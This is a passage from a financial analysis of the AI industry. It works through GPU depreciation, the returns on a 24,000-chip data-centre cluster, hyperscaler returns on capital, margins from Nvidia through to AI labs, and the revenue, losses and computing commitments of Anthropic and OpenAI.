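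An alternative called sum-of-years-digits charges more in the early years. For a six-year life, the digits sum to 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21, so the charge is 6/21 of the cost in year one, 5/21 in year two and so on down to 1/21 in year six. For the H100, the charge falls from $11,400 in the first year to $1,900 in the last, which matches the cash the chip brings in much more closely.

For a firm whose fleet isn't growing, the choice of depreciation method makes little difference, because old and new chips balance out. The hyperscalers' fleets are growing fast and consist mostly of young chips, which earn the most relative to their straight-line charge. By Zeoli's estimate, straight-line depreciation equals 31% of the cash a fleet earns when the fleet grows by 50% a year, and 40% when it doesn't grow. Margins would therefore fall by about nine points if growth stopped, even if every chip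 lasted its full six years.

### The return on one cluster

Depreciation doesn't tell an owner whether a cluster was worth buying. That depends on the cash it brings in each year:

C = (n × 8,760 × u × p) − E − B − M

Here n is the number of chips, 8,760 is the hours in a year, u is the share of hours that customers pay for, p is the hourly rent, E is electricity, B is rent for the building and M is upkeep. If the cluster costs P and lasts L years with no resale value, its yearly return is the rate r that makes the future cash worth exactly the price:

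P = C/(1 + r) + C/(1 + r)² + … + C/(1 + r)ᴸ

The purchase makes money if the rate of return, r, is higher than the owner's cost of capital from lenders and shareholders. Some published cost formulas, such as the one in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), spread the price over the chip's life but leave out the cost of borrowing, so they understate the cost of chips.

Take a cluster of 24,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, which SemiAnalysis equates with 50 megawatts.

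- **Price.** Cao and colleagues give $600,000 for a new system with eight B200s, a close relative of the GB300. That is $75,000 a chip. Adding a quarter for networks and storage, which is an assumption, brings the cluster to $2.25 billion, or $45 million per megawatt. Nvidia's own estimate for the Ohio campus implies $35 million to $47 million.
- **Rent.** CoreWeave's prices for four- and five-year contracts work out at $4.76 to $5.95 per chip an hour. The example uses $5 and assumes that customers pay for 90% of the hours, which gives $946 million a year.
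- **Electricity.** *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) has baseline costs of about 14 cents per kilowatt-hour for a site with 500,000 GPUs and 21 cents for a smaller one. At 21 cents, with 30% extra for cooling and other losses, the bill is about $120 million.
- **Building and upkeep.** At the rent Fluidstack agreed with Cipher Mining, the building costs $90 million a year. Upkeep at 3% of the purchase price, the rate in *Beyond Benchmarks*, is $68 million.

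That leaves $668 million a year. Over six years the return is about 19%, at the top of the "teens" that SemiAnalysis says neoclouds usually earn on long contracts. The example leaves out staff and taxes, which would lower the return. The cluster pays for itself in 3.4 years. Carpinelli and colleagues estimated about one year, but they used on-demand rents, which are much higher.

The table changes one input at a time, each by about a third.

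| | Cash a year, $ billion | Total cash, $ billion | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.67 | 4.0 | 19% |
| Chips last four years, not six | 0.67 | 2.7 | 7% |
| Rent is $3.33 an hour, not $5 | 0.35 | 2.1 | −2% |
| Customers pay for 60% of hours, not 90% | 0.35 | 2.1 | −2% |
| Electricity costs 14 cents, not 21 | 0.71 | 4.2 | 22% |

Rent and use affect the return most, and equally, because the owner's income is one multiplied by the other. Idle chips draw less power, though, which could raise the return in the 60% case to about 1%. A shorter life reduces the return less because it removes the last years of income, which are worth the least today. Still, a four-year life would give a return of 7%, about what CoreWeave expected to pay on its loan backed by a Meta contract, so almost nothing would be left for its shareholders.

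The starting case assumes that rent stays at $5 for six years, which only a long contract can ensure. If the owner rented out the cluster by the hour and the price fell by 18% a year, as the A100's did, it would bring in only $2.0 billion and lose money. If a five-year contract fixed the rent at $5 and the rent halved in year six, the return would still be about 16%. The length of the first contract matters far more to the owner than the useful life used in the accounts.

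The accounts could also hide a poor return for years. If the chips last four years but the owner depreciates them over six, it reports an operating profit of $293 million a year for four years and then writes off the remaining $750 million of their cost. Its total profit over those years is $422 million, which is the cash it collected minus the price of the chips.

### The return on a whole company

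A firm's return on invested capital is its yearly operating profit after tax divided by the money shareholders and lenders have invested in it. This return can fall even when every new project makes money. A firm that earns $60 billion a year on $150 billion of capital has a return of 40%. If it invests another $150 billion at 15%, its overall return drops to 27.5%. Shareholders are still better off if the new capital costs less than 15%.

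Operating profit as a share of net property (buildings and equipment after depreciation) roughly shows how this return is changing. The ratio overstates the return because it ignores tax and other kinds of capital, but its direction is informative. Alphabet's net property grew from $171.0 billion to $246.6 billion in 2025, while its operating profit rose from $112.4 billion to $129.0 billion (edgar.tools, 2026), so the ratio fell from 66% to 52%. By September 2026 it was probably around 45%, based on annualised third-quarter profit. Microsoft's ratio fell from 81% to 63% between its fiscal years 2024 and 2025.

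Unfinished data centres explain only part of the fall in Alphabet's ratio, which still dropped from 93% to 77% when assets not yet in service ($78.6 billion at the end of 2025) are excluded. But Alphabet's profit rose by $16.6 billion that year. The increase was 22% of the property it added, well above the interest rate it pays to borrow. The 22% figure overstates the return on the new data centres if Alphabet's advertising business would have grown without them.

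Meta's return has fallen more sharply. Its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 37% lower than a year earlier, partly because of legal settlements, while its capital had grown, so its return on capital fell by more than 37%. Amazon's record operating margin doesn't show that the company has avoided the same trend, because a margin compares profit with sales, not with the cost of the servers.

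S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) says an investment boom reverses when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. No hyperscaler publishes that return. The paper also found that capex relative to depreciation is above its dot-com peak, so most of the cost of this boom has yet to be deducted from the firms' profits. Calcalist reported analysts' forecasts that the four largest firms' depreciation could exceed $430 billion a year within five years.

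## Which firms earn the profits

In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia made an operating profit of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion. In roughly the same months, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $27 billion. Users also pay for AI through Microsoft, Google and smaller firms, but they don't yet pay for most of what Nvidia sells. Nvidia's customers buy chips with cash from their older businesses and money from lenders and investors, because they expect users to pay later. Different firms may earn the profits once the data centres are running.

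### One quarter, five results

A firm can lead on one measure of profit and trail on another. Anthropic, which published full accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, had very different results for July to September depending on the measure.

| Measure | $ billion | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 | What customers paid, or owe, for the quarter's services |
| Operating result | −0.6 | Revenue minus the costs of running the business |
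| Adjusted operating result | about +2.5 | The same, without pay in shares and non-cash donations |
| Operating cash flow | about +2.7 | Cash in minus cash out, from running the business |
| Net result | −23.3 | Everything, including changes in the value of financial contracts |

The revenue, the net loss and both operating results come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The cash figure is the nine-month total of $6.6 billion in *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, minus the $3.9 billion for the first six months. Nearly all of the net loss came from convertible notes like those Amazon holds. When Anthropic's value rises, the shares it has promised to the noteholders are worth more, so it records a loss without paying anybody.

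Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying the direct cost of what a firm sold, but before paying for research, sales staff and head office. Nvidia's was 74.8% in the latest quarter. Anthropic's can't be worked out from its computing bill because, as Sacra points out, that bill covers more than answering customers' requests.

### Margins from the chipmakers to the labs

| Firm | Quarter | Revenue, $ billion | Operating profit, $ billion | Operating margin |
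|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | August–October 2026 | 115.8 | 77.5 | 67% |
| SK Hynix (memory) | October–December 2025 | about 23 | about 13 | 58% |
| TSMC | October–December 2025 | 33.7 | 18.2 | 54% |
| Broadcom | August–October 2025 | 18.0 | 7.5 | 42% |
| Amazon Web Services | July–September 2026 | 46.0 | 17.8 | 39% |
| Google Cloud | July–September 2026 | 30.7 | 11.1 | 36% |
| Microsoft Azure | July–September 2026 | not published | not published | not published |
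| CoreWeave | July–September 2026 | 3.7 | – | 4% a year earlier |
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | 17.0 | −0.6 | −3% |
| OpenAI | July–September 2026 | 10.0 | −13.5 | −135% |

Operating margins fall almost steadily from the chipmakers to the AI labs. The figures for SK Hynix, TSMC and Broadcom are about a year old, and those firms probably earn more now.

The cloud margins cover both AI and ordinary services, and they depend on how many years the firms expect their servers to last. Azure's revenue grew 48% in the quarter (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*), but Microsoft reports Azure's profit only as part of a larger division.

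A margin also leaves out how much money a firm had to invest. Amazon Web Services made $17.8 billion of operating profit in the quarter and spent $51.1 billion on buildings and equipment. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it needs far less capital for each dollar it earns. CoreWeave needs a lot of capital, and interest took 23% of its revenue both in the latest quarter and a year earlier. Its operating margin in the earlier quarter was 4%, so paying its lenders left no profit for shareholders.

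### Scarcity and economic rent

Economic rent is profit above what a firm needs to keep supplying. Suppose the owners of a $10 billion factory would stay in business for a return of 10%, or $1 billion a year. If the factory makes $3 billion a year in profit, $2 billion of that is rent. Customers could pay $2 billion less each year and the factory would still run.

A data centre needs many things at once, so the supplier of the scarcest one has the strongest bargaining position. Suppose a lab's customers pay it $100 a day for the use of a server. Making the chips and memory costs $20 a day over the server's life, and the building, electricity and staff cost $30, which leaves $50. If only one company makes a suitable chip, labs bid against each other until most of the $50 goes to the chipmaker. If memory then runs short while customers still pay $100, the memory makers can demand part of the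 $50, because the chipmaker can't finish its chips without memory.

Memory shows how quickly rent can appear. In 2023, after a glut, SK Hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won on sales of 32.8 trillion. In the last three months of 2025, it sold as much as in all of 2023, with an operating margin of 58%. Some of the change came from selling more of the fast memory that AI chips need, but prices also rose steeply. In February 2026, the research firm TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary memory chips to almost double within a quarter. New memory factories take years to build, so the makers can collect this rent for a while, though in the past they have tended to build too much capacity and then lose money.

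Nvidia now has to share some of its profit with its suppliers, and it expects its gross margin to dip from 75% to 71–72%. On quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, a fall of 3.5 points would move about $4 billion a quarter from Nvidia to its suppliers. If memory made up a third of Nvidia's costs, a 42% rise in memory prices would explain the whole dip. But the dip is weak evidence that memory makers have gained a lasting share, because Nvidia's margin also tends to fall when it introduces a new product, and its Vera Rubin systems are new. In early 2025, when its Blackwell chips were new, Nvidia forecast a margin of about 71%, and a year later the margin was back at about 75%.

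Even after the dip, Nvidia would keep far more than it needs to stay in business. Parts and manufacturing take about 25 cents of each dollar of its sales, and research and other expenses take 8, so it could sell its chips for about a third of their present price and still cover its costs. Not all of the other two-thirds is rent, because Nvidia's investors paid for many years of research that could have failed, and they would have needed the prospect of a large reward to do so.

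Nvidia protects itself from shortages by ordering far ahead. As of July 2026, it had promised to buy $279 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity. The parts in its October quarter's sales cost about $29 billion, and at that pace the orders would last nearly ten quarters. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia expects to grow about 75% in its fiscal year to January 2028. That would raise its annual revenue to roughly $720 billion and its parts costs to about $200 billion, and the orders would then last only 16 months.

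Those orders also leave less capacity for AMD, Google and anyone else who wants to build accelerators, which helps keep Nvidia's products scarce. But in a slump, Nvidia would still owe TSMC and the memory makers for parts it might not need, and since it brings out a new generation about once a year, some of those parts could go out of date before it used them.

### What the labs earn and what they spend

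Anthropic's 2026 results show how much of a lab's income can go to its computing suppliers. The figures for January to March are the published totals minus the later quarters.

| 2026 | Revenue, $ billion | Computing costs, $ billion | Revenue per $1 of computing | Operating result, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 4.7 | 3.4 | $1.40 | −1.7 |
| April–June | 11.6 | 5.6 | $2.08 | +1.0 |
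| July–September | 17.0 | 9.9 | $1.72 | −0.6 |

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 Anthropic collected less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. By the spring of 2026 it collected more than two dollars. Then the trend reversed. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and computing costs by $4.3 billion, so about 80 cents of each extra dollar went to the firms that own or supply the machines, up from 32 cents between the first and second quarters.

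Rijo reported that Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of short-term computing and $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations. If Anthropic paid the 60% premium that CoreWeave charges for short contracts, the same computing would have cost about $3.1 billion under long contracts, and the company would have made an operating profit of $1.3 billion. On that assumption, nearly $2 billion of what it paid was a premium that went to firms with spare machines that summer.

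Nolan noted that price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the two quarters, a small amount beside the $5.4 billion increase. Some of the revenue may not last, though. Five customers provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of this year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

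OpenAI loses far more. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, up almost 50% in three months, while its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The loss shrank from 150% of revenue to 109%, but adjusted costs rose by $4.1 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion. Including pay in shares, the loss was about $13.5 billion.

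In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' summary of its accounts. Zitron (2026) first reported the accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* and gave a net loss of about $38.5 billion, while Cape Fear Advisors gave $60.4 billion. Net losses at both labs include large non-cash items, so the operating loss is the better guide to the business.

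The labs' revenues aren't quite comparable because Anthropic and OpenAI count some sales through cloud companies differently. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a customer pays Amazon $100 for Claude, Anthropic's model, and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of cost. On some such sales, OpenAI would record only its $80 share as revenue. The profit is the same either way. If the cloud companies kept a fifth of the sales they handle for Anthropic, its third-quarter revenue on OpenAI's method would be about $15.3 billion, still 50% higher than OpenAI's.

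### Whether the labs can pay

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue | about $80 billion (end of October, estimate) | about $50 billion (end of November) |
| Computing payments | $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027, then about $116 billion a year to 2030 | about $750 billion by the end of 2030 |
| Money in hand | about $250 billion after its share sale | more than $130 billion in September |
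| Latest cash result | about +$2.7 billion in the third quarter | −$45 billion forecast for 2026 |

Anthropic's computing payments for the coming year roughly equal its revenue at the third-quarter pace, which would leave nothing for staff or for computing it hasn't yet ordered. Sacra reports that about $447.5 billion of its commitments fall before 2031, so payments rise to an average of $116 billion a year after September 2027. At $1.72 of revenue for each dollar of computing, Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, three times its third-quarter pace. By September, its customers had committed to pay $13.8 billion, up from $10.8 billion in June.

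Anthropic has large cash reserves. It held $131.9 billion in September and has since received $91.6 billion from its public share sale and $26 billion from a private sale alongside it, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). If it had no other costs, this money would cover its computing payments into 2029 even with no revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total it had raised before the listing at $141 billion and its cash at $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money.

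Anthropic will probably use cash faster. Tully found that its capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026 because it rented nearly everything, but it now plans to buy the chips for some data centres itself.

OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, about 80% more than it had forecast, and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It expects its revenue to triple to about $105 billion in 2027. Those forecasts imply total spending of about $145 billion that year, including staff. If OpenAI has to pay $750 billion for computing by the end of 2030, about $200 billion a year must fall due from 2028 to 2030.

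The revenue forecast already looks doubtful. Radar Digital reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, almost the same as in September and nearly 20% below the company's expectations for the quarter. If annualised revenue grew from $50 billion by the same amount each month, it would have to reach $160 billion by the end of 2027 to average $105 billion over the year.

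Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reports that in July OpenAI showed investors a forecast of negative $278 billion in free cash flow for 2026 to 2030. Even if that total still holds and all of the $130 billion is cash, OpenAI has to raise roughly another $100 billion. It has been struggling to close a $20 billion round. It might still manage, since investors gave Anthropic more than that in a single month, but Anthropic was close to breaking even at the time.

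### Where a user's $100 goes

Suppose a user pays Anthropic $100 directly, on the terms of the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's own costs are public. To show where the money goes after that, the table uses the costs of the 24,000-chip cluster that brought in $946 million a year in the discussion of data centre returns.

| Step | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The lab pays for computing | $58 | Reported |
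| The lab pays for staff, sales and everything else | $45 | Reported |
| The lab's operating result | −$3 | Reported |
| *Of the $58:* chips, servers and networks, spread over six years | $23 | Estimated from the cluster |
| electricity | $7 | Estimated from the cluster |
| the building | $6 | Estimated from the cluster |
| upkeep | $4 | Estimated from the cluster |
| the data centre owner's operating profit | $18 | Estimated from the cluster |
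| *Of the $23:* Nvidia's sales | $18 | Assumed to be 80% |
| *Of Nvidia's $18:* operating profit | $12 | Reported margin applied to an estimate |
| parts and manufacturing | $5 | Reported margin applied to an estimate |

The owner's $18 is a cautious estimate. At Amazon Web Services' operating margin, it would be about $22. The amounts for TSMC and the memory makers are small. Even if suppliers with 55% margins received the whole $5, they would make less than $3 of operating profit.

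The data centre's owner seems to earn more than Nvidia, but it has to tie up far more money. If the owner needs a 10% return on the equipment, which on average is half written off, about $7 of its $18 goes to covering that return. That leaves $11 of profit above the required return, compared with nearly $12 for Nvidia. A firm that runs the lab's models on its own chips, as Google does, could also keep part of Nvidia's share.

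Nvidia does better than the table suggests because the table spreads the price of the chips over six years of use, while buyers pay at the start. As long as customers buy more chips each year than they wear out, Nvidia's income far exceeds what users pay for AI. If purchases stopped growing, Nvidia's income would stop growing too, even if users paid more for AI every year.

OpenAI had about $235 of operating costs, including pay in shares, for each $100 of revenue in the third quarter. Investors covered the $135 difference, and the firms that sell computing to OpenAI collected a large part of it.

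### Gains on the labs' shares

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia also report gains and losses on their stakes in the labs, which change their net income but not their operating income.

A mark-up of about $50.5 billion on its Anthropic stake added to Amazon's profit for April to June 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which quotes Amazon's filing. In the next quarter, Amazon's net income fell 2.4% from a year earlier, to $20.69 billion, although operating income at Amazon Web Services rose 55%. Amazon attributed the fall to $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the same quarter of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Without those 2025 gains, and assuming a tax rate of 21%, net income would have risen by about half.

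As Anthropic's value rose in the first nine months of 2026, the company booked losses of $94.3 billion, mostly on the convertible notes it owed, while its shareholders booked gains. Mowshowitz attributes the resulting net loss to "the stock going up". Amazon has previously left its gains on the notes out of net income until the notes became shares, so the November listing could bring it another very large one-off profit.

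These swings will be harder to predict now that Anthropic's shares trade every day. Before the listing, press reports valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion. It listed at $1.5 trillion and has since slipped to $1.4 trillion. Amazon's holding was worth $238.7 billion in September, so a 10% change in its value would be about $24 billion, nearly as much as Amazon's operating income for a quarter.

At Alphabet, another large shareholder in Anthropic, net income instead understated how well the business did. It fell to $26.2 billion in the third quarter while operating income rose 30%.

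Gains on shares affected Nvidia's net income less than Amazon's. Nvidia's figures show that its operating income rose 22% between its last two quarters, while its net income rose only 9%. If net income had been the same share of operating income in both quarters, it would have been about $6 billion lower in the earlier one. Gains on shares probably account for most of that difference.

Microsoft accounts for OpenAI differently, because it owns enough of the lab to include a share of OpenAI's profits or losses in its own results. OpenAI's losses therefore lower Microsoft's profit, but a higher valuation for OpenAI doesn't by itself raise it. At a 27% stake, Microsoft's share of OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss would be about $3.6 billion before tax. Microsoft also records a gain when OpenAI sells new shares to others at a high price, and it reported a gain of this kind of $7.6 billion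 for the last quarter of 2025, after OpenAI's restructuring.

The suppliers have kept adding to these stakes. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD were among the companies that agreed to invest $26 billion in Anthropic as it listed, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. All four sell computing or chips that Anthropic uses, so they have invested in the lab as well as in supplying it.

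### Who will profit later

Nvidia's supporters expect chips to stay scarce. Kerravala argues that Nvidia's real protection is the systems, software and supply chain built around its chips, which a rival would need years to copy. Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the fiscal year to January 2028 from 70% to 75%, and its supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

For that forecast to hold, hyperscalers would have to spend $360 billion with Nvidia, if they still account for about half of the $720 billion. The four largest firms may spend $1 trillion on capital projects in 2027, including about $600 billion on computing equipment. Nvidia would therefore need about 60% of their equipment spending, while Google and Amazon are promoting their own chips. Amazon plans to sell its Trainium chips outside its own cloud by the end of 2027, according to 鲍, and says that customers who used its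 own processors saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter. The surplus of servers that brokers described in November is another reason for caution about the forecast.

Amazon's Andy Jassy thinks cloud providers will do well because no single AI lab will dominate. He told investors that six to eight comparable frontier models will exist within two or three years and that most companies will use several of them. Amazon sells many models through one service, Bedrock, so the labs would then compete on price while Amazon kept the customer. Jassy expects Amazon Web Services to reach $1 trillion in annual revenue in five to ten years, which would require growth of 18% to 40% a year from today's $184 billion.

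Jassy is describing his own product, but the labs' dependence on the clouds' marketplaces supports his claim. However, the clouds invest the most, and they can earn good margins and still earn a poor return if rivals build too much at the same time. The largest labs are also starting to bypass them. Anthropic's plan to equip its own data centres would take rent away from the clouds, along with some of the risk.

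The investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November were betting that AI labs would profit. Their best evidence is the rise in revenue per dollar of computing since 2025, which shows that a lab can raise its income much faster than its costs. On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core business plan is to have its models improve their successors, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A lab that managed this well ahead of the others could earn large profits, because its technology would be scarcer than chips.

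A lead like that has been hard to keep. Sacra found that customers often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work to whichever has the better model. The coding company Cursor built its own model on one that the Chinese lab Moonshot had published for anyone to use. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI regained its growth in the third quarter partly through "aggressive price cuts". Growth stalled again in the autumn. Still, investors seem to expect some labs to do much better than others. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that their valuations "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another".

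If the labs, the clouds and the chipmakers all compete hard, their customers will keep most of the benefit. Token prices fell sharply in 2026 even while GPU rents rose, and Anthropic's customers kept the $600 million they saved from its price cuts. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American firms kept only about 2% of the value created by their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that buyers received nearly all the rest through lower prices and better products.

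That average covers many industries, and a few firms, Microsoft among them, kept much more. It also doesn't show who bears the losses along the way. After the telecom boom, households and businesses got cheap internet access over fibre that bankrupt carriers had paid for. AI customers could gain in the same way, at the expense of whoever financed the data centres. Suppliers' accounts would not show this gain. If a company pays a lab $100 for work that used to cost it $300, the lab reports $100 of revenue. The $200 saving shows up, if anywhere, in the company's own profit or in lower prices for its customers.
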